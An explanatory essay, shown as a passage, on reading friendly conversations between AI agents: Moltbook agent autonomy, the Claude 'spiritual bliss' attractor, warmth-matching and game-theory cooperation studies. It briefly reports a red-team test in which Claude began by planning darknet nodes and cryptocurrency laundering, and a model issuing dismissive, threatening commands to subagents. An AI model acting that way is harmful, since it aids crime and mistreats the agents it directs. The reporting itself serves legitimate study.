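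The percentages are less informative than they look. An agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post, so the gaps can vary when nobody intervenes. If an agent woke every four hours and posted at random on half of its visits, its ratio would be about 0.71, which falls in the unclear group. If an agent otherwise posted every four hours but its computer was off for two days, forty gaps of four hours and one of 48 would give a ratio of about 1.3, and the agent would count as human-influenced. An owner can also schedule prompts at regular hours, which could make human-directed posts look autonomous. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and found no significant association between irregular timing and signs of human involvement in the wording of posts.

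Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. This suggests that their owners were attentive, but an owner can restore an agent quickly without telling it what to write. Li also attributes a rise in regularly timed posting over the next few days to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration, which is hard to reconcile with a reset that applied to every agent.

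Li's work on where particular themes came from bears more directly on friendly language. None of six themes that had attracted wide attention, including claims of consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, the affectionate-sounding phrase "my human", appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown. Li traced it to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. A reader who took the phrase as a sign of attachment would have been responding to the script. As Li recounts, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

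An agent that nobody prompts still follows instructions that people have written. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out step by step. The site's instructions include the line "be the friend who shows up". This line may have had little effect by itself, since the study found that agents ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Still, the word "friend" was in the instructions before any agent used it in a post. Agents also rarely kept up a relationship. Among agents that posted, 91.4 per cent never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

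Owners add their own instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, sometimes in detail and sometimes loosely. The files stay on the owner's machine, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that they are not accessible from Moltbook. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) also treats agents' system prompts as hidden from outsiders. Some owners stay involved long after set-up. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that those whose agents produced more varied posts tended to supply new material and revise it when the output became repetitive. The researchers had selected agents partly for their originality, so these owners may be more active than most.

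This uncertainty applies to individual agents as well as to the whole network. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* describes the site as populated exclusively by autonomous agents, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) finds no way to tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that some posts may come from people imitating agents. The evidence supports the claim that human instructions shaped the agents' behaviour in general, but it does not support a firm figure for the share of posts that people prompted, and there is no count of the posts that people typed. A warm exchange between two Moltbook agents is therefore hard to interpret unless their owners publish the instructions and the logs.

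### What to find out before interpreting a transcript

Zhou and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" with each set of generated conversations. It records, among other things, whether one agent or several took part, what information each had, whether people were involved and whether the agents had memory. The fine-tuning result and the experience of Moltbook suggest some additions. Before reading anything into a friendly exchange, a judge should know:

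- how many model calls produced the text, and whether any call wrote lines for more than one speaker;
- which model and version voiced each speaker, with what sampling settings, and whether anyone had fine-tuned it on generated dialogues;
- the full prompt for each speaker, including personality files and any platform instructions in force on that date, since Moltbook's instructions changed six times in forty days;
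- what each speaker's instance could see of the others' goals, secrets, memories and private reasoning;
- whether the characters could refuse or leave, and what brought the conversation to an end;
- which lines people typed, prompted or edited, and whether any earlier lines came from another run, which also matters if researchers replay the conversation to study the model's internal activity;
- how many versions of the conversation existed, and how someone chose this one.

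If nobody knows which mode produced a transcript, it is safer to treat it as a script, because a single author writing both sides can make them agree without having a cooperative disposition.

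## Explaining why copies of a model grow friendly when they talk

Suppose complete logs of the robot scene show that separate instances of the model played Wren and Tolly, that neither instance saw the other's instructions, and that nobody edited the result. The robots still end the night as friends, so something other than a single writer steering them both must explain the warmth. Researchers have seen a similar drift toward friendliness in conversations that had no story.

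### Two copies of Claude with no task

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long report on the model's tests. In one test, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They were warm from the start, and later they thanked each other profusely and became spiritual or poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji) or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of thirty turns, the word "love" appeared in 95 per cent of the transcripts, and an average of about 53 times per transcript.

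Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90 per cent figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave that figure only for the turn to consciousness and existence, and wrote that "most" conversations reached the cosmic themes.

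When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the bliss state within fifty turns. In one of these, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering but ended by writing "The gateless gate stands open."

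### Warmth written into the prompt

A separate instance can still get its friendliness from its own prompt. In the simulated town of Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023), the software gave the model a summary of an agent's relevant memories before the agent spoke. When John Lin stopped to ask Eddy Lin about his music project, Eddy's prompt stated that John was his father, was caring and wanted to hear about his schoolwork. Eddy replied, "Hey Dad, it's going well." The summary is enough to explain his tone. (The town's first published code did not even keep the speakers separate, since it used script mode.)

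The agents also stored what happened to them, so a pleasant chat could enter the prompt for the next chat. This can make a script friendlier without anyone rewriting it. A private goal can also make an agent friendlier. If Tolly's prompt gives it the goal of keeping every robot in the depot running, Tolly will probably be kind to Wren.

The prompts for Claude Opus 4 described no relationship and set no goal, but the situation still suggested a kind of scene. The instances typically opened by saying how interesting it was to meet another AI. Two strangers with time to spare and a shared interest probably get on well in most of the fiction and forum posts a model learns from.

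### The polite default that post-training adds

Park and colleagues also suspected that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, had made the townspeople too polite and cooperative. This was an early observation about a 2023 system, and they did not test it. Their controlled comparison removed the agents' memory, planning and reflection, but not the tuning.

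Versions of a model saved during training provide more direct evidence. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes conversations between copies of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish such versions. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates sample answers, the copies often repeated stock courtesies, such as thanking each other for a kind offer of help. Early in the last stage, reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had settled into lines such as "Just being. Together." This change happened within one stage of post-training, so pre-training alone cannot explain it. But five conversations per version is a small sample, and conversations between copies of the released OLMo models did not settle into any single pattern.

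In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discuss conversations they ran at Anthropic between copies of Claude. Bowman thinks that models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warmer, more curious direction, and that fifty rounds of this produce mantras and spiral emoji. Neither claims to have shown this. Comparing successive Claude models cannot isolate the cause, because they differ in their pre-training data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning.

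### Replies that match the partner's tone

People tend to adapt their language to the person they are talking to, and language models do too. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took dialogues from everyday conversation, film scripts and radio interviews, and had sixteen models replace one speaker's lines. They compared each new line with the original human line and with a random line from the same collection. In 81 per cent of the combinations of model and collection, the models' lines were significantly closer in length to the partner's last line than random lines were, and in 85 per cent they shared significantly more of its words. The models' lines often matched the partner's more closely than the original human lines had, in length in 62.5 per cent of the combinations and in shared words in 79 per cent.

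Base models generally matched their partners more than instruction-tuned models did, which suggests that the habit comes from predicting text rather than from being trained to be polite. Chatty, informal text is likely to be followed by more of the same. In real ChatGPT conversations, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users adapted to the model less than it adapted to them. But resemblance does not always come from copying. According to *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), tuned models share more grammar with their partner's lines than people do, but are no more likely than people to reuse a construction once their partner has used it.

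These three studies measured features such as length, vocabulary and grammar, so they are only indirect evidence about warmth. Ko and Geiping measured it more directly by having another model score flattery in debates between models. Models flattered more when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated copies of themselves.

### A toy model of the drift

A polite default and a habit of matching can together make a conversation grow friendlier. The following toy model uses invented numbers that nobody has fitted to real conversations. Score the warmth of each line from 0 to 10, and let

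next warmth = 2 + 0.7 × current warmth.

The 0.7 represents matching, since a warmer line gets a warmer reply. The 2 is the warmth that the model adds whatever its partner has just said. If Wren's opening line scores 3, the following lines score 4.1, 4.87 and 5.41. If it scores 9, they score 8.3, 7.81 and 7.47. Both conversations approach the value w that reproduces itself:

w = 2 + 0.7w, so w = 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.67.

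Each reply closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance. After ten replies, the conversation that began at 3 has risen to about 6.56, and the one that began at 9 has fallen to about 6.73. Someone who had seen only one of these conversations would report that the copies were growing friendlier or cooling off, depending on which one they saw.

The result depends on both the matching and the default. With perfect matching and no default, the conversation stays as warm as its opening line, whether that line is a 3 or a 9. If each reply is 5 per cent warmer than the line before, an opening of 3 reaches the top of the scale in about 25 replies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* gives a similar explanation, in which a slight bias grows as a model keeps building on its own output.

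Amplification alone does not explain everything Anthropic saw. Clara Collier, an interviewer from *Asterisk*, pointed out that it should make the conversations more and more manic, whereas Claude's tend to fade into near silence. Fish added that if each reply reinforced the talk of consciousness, the philosophy should get deeper. Instead, the conversations move from philosophy to manic joy to calm. A single warmth score cannot represent those changes of subject, so the toy model explains at most why the tone settles.

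### Nothing to argue over and no way to leave

The copies of Claude also had no reason to argue. Neither had to get anything from the other, and thanking each other had no downside. By contrast, when separate instances had to haggle over a price in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most of them failed to reach a deal.

The set-up may also have prolonged the gratitude. People normally exchange thanks and good wishes at the end of a conversation, and it is polite to answer a goodbye with another. If the software requires replies until the thirtieth turn, the models have to continue the farewell. This would explain why Claude Opus 4 usually stopped before the spiritual stage when it could leave. Other models also get stuck saying goodbye. In one pattern described in the Alignment Forum post, goodbyes took up 30 to 50 per cent of the turns. Even when one copy of Claude played an office worker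 with a spreadsheet to finish, the pair ended up exchanging emoji hugs and more goodbyes.

Claude's tone can be much cooler when it has work to do. The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that internal users sometimes found the model "disrespectful" towards subagents, the instances it assigned tasks to. Some of its commands seemed shouty or dismissive, and one warned a subagent that it might die as an earlier subagent had. Anthropic suggests that curt commands may just be efficient. In an open-ended conversation with a copy of itself, however, the same model wrote, "This was real. Thank you." Neither tone alone would be a good guide to how the model generally treats other instances.

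### Telling the opening, the prompt and the model apart

If conversations with cold and warm openings reach the same level of warmth, something that stayed in place throughout set that level, not the opening lines. It could be the model's weights or any standing instructions. If both robots' prompts include "You are loyal friends", that sentence can add warmth to every reply, as the 2 does in the toy model, and the conversations would then converge because of the script.

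To tell whether the ending of a conversation between copies comes from the script or the model, a researcher needs to change the opening message while keeping the system prompt fixed, then change the system prompt, and then try a different model. If the ending changes with the opening or the prompt, the script explains it. If it stays the same after both changes but differs between models, it reflects something in the model. System prompts are easy to overlook. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader noticed that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs, and asked whether they had received only the stated prompt, "You are a helpful assistant".

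Some of the evidence on Claude Opus 4 suggests that the friendliness comes from the model itself. Bowman tried to steer conversations towards the dark prophecies that people had posted online from other exchanges between copies of Claude. He got almost none, while the bliss state kept appearing. Some safety tests also ended in spiritual language after starting on very different subjects. But Bowman says that prompts can steer the conversation elsewhere, and only 13 per cent of the safety tests reached the bliss state within fifty turns, which shows that tasks and roles usually kept it away for at least that long.

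Ko and Geiping tested more systematically whether endings depend on the model. They ran twenty-turn debates on twenty controversial topics, mostly between two copies of one model on opposite sides, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content. The conversations started out similar, then diverged towards endings typical of each model. By the researchers' measure, Gemini Flash had the most distinctive endings, while those of Nemotron and Grok 4.1 were much less distinctive. The pattern held when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and when the researchers repeated some of the debates with different random seeds. Every debate opened with a neutral statement, so the results show that models have characteristic endings, but not that a cold conversation would become warm.

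Those endings are not always friendly. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.84 between copies of Nvidia's Nemotron but only 0.12 between copies of Grok 4.1 under the same debate rules. Copies of GPT-5.2 tend to design things together. According to the Alignment Forum post, a chat about climbing between two of them ended with both repeating "Grades are local." Even when a system prompt banned frameworks, protocols and similar structures, the copies had built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. They stayed on the subject only when the same ban came with a request to talk about climbing, and then they did so in all three runs. If GPT-5.2 played Wren and Tolly on a free evening, the two characters might well spend it revising a charging schedule.

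Conversations between copies of Claude now end differently too. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, using variants of the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common subject or ending |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32 per cent ended in spiritual bliss |
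| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 per cent ended in exchanges of single emoji |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 per cent ended in exchanges of single emoji |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 55 per cent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. All the models received the same kind of prompts, so the differences between them probably come from the models themselves. Anthropic writes that the models have distinct "personalities", but is unsure whether these are personalities in a meaningful sense or only trained habits of style.

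Conversations between different models are harder to interpret, because a line can reflect the partner's tendencies as well as the writer's. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average 27 per cent of the way from its usual ending towards its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent. If GPT-4.1 nano wrote Tolly's lines and a gushing model wrote Wren's, Tolly's warmth might reflect the gushing model's tendencies more than GPT-4.1 nano's.

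### Why answering in kind is not concern

Even a tendency that clearly belongs to the model may have little to do with the partner's welfare. Suppose Wren has been chatting happily, at a warmth of 9, until its battery runs so low that it can manage only a few curt words, which score 3. In the toy model, the warmth of Tolly's reply drops from 8.3 to 4.1. Wren needs more help but gets a cooler reply, because the formula includes Wren's tone but not its battery level. For the same reason, Tolly would reply to a cheerful Wren just as warmly whether or not Wren was about to roll off the loading dock.

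The constant 2 makes Tolly pleasant to everyone, whatever they need, so it isn't concern either. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post makes the related point that where a conversation settles may not reveal what a model likes. A person may keep eating crisps until the bowl is empty, although they are already full and each one makes them feel worse. In the same way, a conversation may reach mutual gratitude through many small local habits, without either speaker aiming for it.

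Talk of commitment can arise the same way. In another conversation from the post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and exchanged vows. They sounded devoted to each other, but neither had done anything for the other beyond answering in the same style.

Varying Wren's tone and need separately would help to tell matching from concern. Wren could be cheerful or curt, with a full or flat battery, in all four combinations, with Tolly told the charge level each time. If Tolly offers more help when Wren is cheerful, matching explains the difference. If Tolly offers more help when the battery is flat, even when Wren is rude, something other than matching is involved, although the model might still be following the familiar story in which a good robot rescues an ungrateful one.

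## Changing the story while keeping the stakes the same

Researchers can test whether a familiar story is causing a model to help by changing the story while keeping the choice and its stakes the same. This requires a situation whose gains and losses can be written as numbers, most often the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that each evening Wren and Tolly separately decide whether to share the depot's charger or block it. Neither knows the other's choice until both have chosen. They score points for the parcels they can then deliver:

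| | Wren shares | Wren blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tolly shares | 3 points each | Tolly 0, Wren 5 |
| Tolly blocks | Tolly 5, Wren 0 | 1 point each |

If Wren shares, Tolly scores 5 by blocking and 3 by sharing. If Wren blocks, Tolly scores 1 by blocking and 0 by sharing. So Tolly scores more by blocking whatever Wren does, and the same is true for Wren. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to block. But they would each score more if both shared. In the usual terms, sharing is cooperating and blocking is defecting.

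If the partner cooperates, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3. If the partner defects, the player gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. A selfish player may still cooperate if the game is repeated, because keeping a partner cooperative can earn more points overall. Two players who cooperate for fifty rounds earn 150 points each, while two who defect throughout earn 50. This reason to cooperate disappears in the last round if the players know it is the last. Backward induction extends the argument to the whole game. If both players will defect in the last round anyway, cooperating in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

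### One game in different words

The main control is to change the names, roles, wording and relationships while keeping the payoffs the same. Wren and Tolly could be old friends, rival couriers, or two unnamed players choosing between a circle and a square. Cooperation that comes from the story should appear or disappear as the story changes.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two such prompts for a ten-round game with the payoffs above. The first offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the second offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. Both prompts tell the model to maximise its own points, so any difference in play comes from the wording. A model that avoids the "exploit" option may be reacting only to the word's negative connotation.

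The relationship described in the story probably matters too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points across three models and four games. This evidence is indirect, because the estimate relies on rates reconstructed from published work and an assumed 30 percent reduction in the models' sensitivity. If the estimate is even roughly right, the word "friend" in a prompt could account for a good deal of friendly play.

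The way a prompt presents the stakes can also affect models' choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave fourteen models realistic stories with and without the payoffs written out as numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which disaster follows if neither player gives way, adding the numbers made equilibrium choices 7.7 points more common and choices that maximised the players' combined benefit 10.6 points less common. With the story removed, most models chose to defect in 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Including an already filled-in choice in the prompt can also shift what models choose. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that the size of this shift depended more on how that line was worded than on which model was used.

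### Four open models and two loaded words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the wording step by step. They tested four open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each model played fifty rounds against a copy of itself and received the payoffs and all earlier moves. The system prompt described it as a rational agent and instructed it to maximise its own total. The game description named the prisoner's dilemma and gave mutual defection as its Nash equilibrium.

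When the prompt asked for a one-word answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Llama-3-8B defected about 98 per cent of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then made four cumulative changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
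| Named game, equilibrium stated | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Name of the game removed | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled, then raised by 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| "Cooperate" and "Defect" replaced with "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The change in payoffs turns 3, 1, 5 and 0 into 7, 3, 11 and 1, so the same choices remain better or worse for each player. The larger models kept cooperating at or near 100 per cent through this and the earlier steps. Replacing two words then lowered their cooperation rates to between 36 and 52 per cent, fairly close to what random choices would give. These rates varied widely over the few runs in each condition.

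Llama-3-8B depended on the script just as much, but in the opposite direction. It defected less reliably when the prompt no longer named the game, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it had been responding to the name and not to the payoffs. Someone who tested only the named game would have wrongly concluded that three of the models were generous and the fourth was selfish.

An experiment that keeps the loaded words cannot detect this problem. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies and described the models' play as nice and generous. Their prompt asked the models to pick "cooperate" or "defect". They piloted several versions of the prompt and kept the most consistent one. This makes the results steadier but leaves out the variation that would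 show how much the niceness depends on the prompt.

### Reasoning, new partners and unfamiliar games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also let the models reason before choosing. They measured the results as a distance d from the nearest equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the two players cooperate in shares a and b of the rounds, this works out as

d = √(2a² + 2b²).

The distance d is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. If they cooperate equally often, their cooperation rate is d/2.

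With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B went from 2.00 (complete cooperation) to 0.00 (practically none). Qwen2.5-32B fell to an average of 0.44, with large differences between runs, and Qwen2.5-72B fell to 0.29. When the prompt instead invited the models to reason privately, the three averaged between 0.84 and 1.34, again with much variation.

The system prompt instructed the models to maximise their own payoff, and reasoning may have led them to give that instruction more weight. The reasoned answer therefore may not show the model's real preference, and the one-word answer may not be just a reflex. Defecting was also not obviously the selfish choice. The printed prompts mention many rounds without giving a number, so a selfish player had reason to keep a cooperative partner.

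The larger models' cooperation also depended on the partner, and this kind of reciprocity need not come from goodwill. Two different large models cooperated with each other throughout, but when a large model was paired with Llama-3-8B, both soon defected in nearly every round.

To get further away from the familiar game, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and moves labelled "Circle" and "Square". Six of them were social dilemmas, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The three models that had always cooperated in the named game cooperated in 0 to 39 per cent of rounds in these dilemmas, depending on the model and the game. Another model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one dilemma and almost never in four others.

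The models were not good at playing selfishly either. Over all 48 games, play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 per cent of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, 8 per cent for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. This makes the relabelling result harder to interpret, because "cooperate" is a morally attractive word that also identifies the option that helps the partner. Without that label, a model disposed to help but unable to work out from the payoffs whether to choose the circle or the square would look indifferent. The results mean we can't infer that a model is cooperative because it always chooses "cooperate", but they don't show that the models had no cooperative leaning at all.

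### The pull towards "Cooperate" inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tracked the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B using the logit lens, which decodes the activations after each layer as if it were the last. The prompts listed rounds in which both players had repeatedly defected. Up to layer 23, counting from 0, "Defect" was more probable. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the final layer. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had similar late peaks, at 0.97, but ended at 0.82 and 0.59. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", Llama-3-8B had no late rise.

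The base version of Llama-3-8B rose even more strongly, to about 0.99, with no final correction. The politeness described in the previous section seemed to grow during post-training, but here instruction tuning restrained a pull that the base model already had. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that it comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they did not test this.

They could also control the choice by fixing the model's value along a direction they found in the layer 22 activations, at the last position of the prompt. Moving this value from −30 to +30 steadily raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 0 to 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent text. This is good evidence that the direction affects the decision in this game.

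Whether the direction represents cooperation is much less certain. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Adding the same direction made Llama-3-8B more likely to hunt hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that the direction must therefore encode more than the word "Defect", but a direction for cooperation should have favoured stag. When they repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, each gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the original. Fixing the model's value along these new directions could not produce the same control.

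One of their conclusions conflicts with their own figures. They argue that the final readings of 0.39, 0.82 and 0.59 rank the three models in the same order as their cooperation under step-by-step reasoning. This treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale 0.00 means mutual defection. The model with the strongest final pull towards "Cooperate" cooperated least.

The current version of the paper also corrects earlier ones, which gave Llama-3-70B's final reading as 0.45, leaning towards defection. An earlier experiment was supposed to switch off parts of the model, but a coding error left them all on. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disclose these changes and now use a fixed set of prompts. The relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the internal results, but it would be worth replicating those results independently before relying on them.

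### Twenty-five models under neutral labels

Stable differences between models might be better evidence of dispositions than a single model's score. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Each trial labelled the options with a random pair of neutral letters, such as J and F, and their order changed from round to round.

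In the ten games that measured cooperation, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites about 37 per cent cooperation for people playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The models differed far less in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, so the gap in cooperation does not look like a general difference in ability.

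Some of the gap comes from the design. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine frontier models, the developers' most capable ones, met only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move, and had one trial of each combination. The two groups therefore faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner had defected, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 68.5 and 5.1 per cent of the time. But Opus followed a cooperative move in 72 per cent of cases, and Haiku in only 50 per cent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, and had reacted in the same way, its rate after the first round would have been

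0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent,

instead of about 37. The gap between the two models would shrink from about 31 points to 17. This is only a rough correction, because a partner's behaviour also depends on how the model has treated it.

Different partners can't explain all of the variation in cooperation. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash were in the same group and played under the same rules, but GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. After a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 84 per cent.

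The last round is more informative than the average because a model's partner has no chance to respond. Models could identify this round because the prompt gave the current round number and the total. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, whereas people in such experiments usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61 to 32 per cent, although Affonso's abstract gives 57 per cent for Anthropic's frontier models in general.

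Cooperating in the last round of the standard game gives up 2 points against a cooperative partner and can't earn anything in return. Affonso suggests that these Claude models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself. He also allows that they may not be inclined to apply end-of-game reasoning to such choices. A third possibility is that, after nine rounds of cooperation, a tenth is the natural continuation of the text. The samples are also small, with 72 cooperation trials for Claude Opus 4.6.

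These tendencies also do not carry over reliably from one version of a model to the next, so any claim about a disposition has to name the version. The cooperation rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

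### A disposition or a way of reading the rules

The differences could mean that some models favour their partners more than others do. They could also mean that models interpret the same rules differently, with one treating the scenario as a chance to build trust and another treating it as an exercise with a textbook answer.

Neutral labels do not settle whether a model is cooperative or following a script, because a capable model can recognise the game from its payoffs. The sample replies in Affonso's paper mention cooperating and defecting, although the prompt offered only Option J and Option F. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words of reasoning and "equilibrium" 0.9 times, while GPT-5 Nano used them 0.2 and 2.7 times. So a model can use loaded words in its reasoning even when the prompt leaves them out, and those words may influence its choice.

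A model's way of reading the rules could itself be a disposition if it carries over to other situations. A model that treats a conflict as a question of fairness, whether it involves chargers, fishing rights or meaningless points, has a stable tendency, wherever that tendency came from. If it does this only when it recognises a famous game, it is following that game's script. Varying the cover story would help distinguish these cases. Affonso registered plans to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not run these conditions at scale. His results are good evidence that models differ under one neutral description of the games, but they don't show how much of that difference would remain under another cover story, such as one about two snowed-in robots.

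His findings also don't contradict those of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos. The cooperative models he tested are newer and probably better at working out what an unlabelled option does. They could also write out their reasoning, which the older models could not do in the relabelling test. Neither study used the other's prompts, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

### Larger numbers, other languages and assigned personas

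In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) changed only the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change each player's best choice or the equilibrium, much as converting pounds to pence would not. A player who cares only about the stated payoffs should therefore behave the same way at every scale.

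Han and colleagues had five commercial models play ten rounds against copies of themselves. The setting was a criminal interrogation, and the choices were Option A and Option B. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

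Every model's behaviour changed. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27 per cent of the time at one scale and 91 per cent at another. The range was 24 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, about 10 for Qwen3 and 8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the large shifts happened among the smaller penalties, and the models often moved in opposite directions. Average cooperation across all five varied by only 15 points, which obscured most of the changes in individual models.

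The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. It was largest in English for four of the five models, and the language that produced the most cooperation varied by model. However, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but then included an instruction to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts.

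Each player also received a one-sentence persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The table shows how many percentage points more cooperation the cooperative persona produced than the selfish one. A negative number means the selfish persona produced more cooperation.

| Model | Two smallest scales (no penalty above 1) | Eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
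| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

Only Claude and Gemini responded as one would expect, and only at the larger scales. The setting may be partly responsible, since a "cooperative" suspect usually helps the police and the word could have led some models to betray their partner. This would not explain why the effect in Claude and Gemini reversed with the size of the numbers. Han and colleagues suggest several other causes, including differences in post-training and the way models represent small fractions, but their experiment can't separate them.

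The instruction "You are cooperative" often failed to produce cooperative play, even though it is about as direct as a script can be. A judge therefore can't simply subtract the expected effect of a friendly persona and credit the model with the rest. In all five models, a player's next choice also depended strongly on its own previous move, more than on its partner's. A long run of cooperation may therefore provide little more evidence than its first few moves.

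### The variations a test needs

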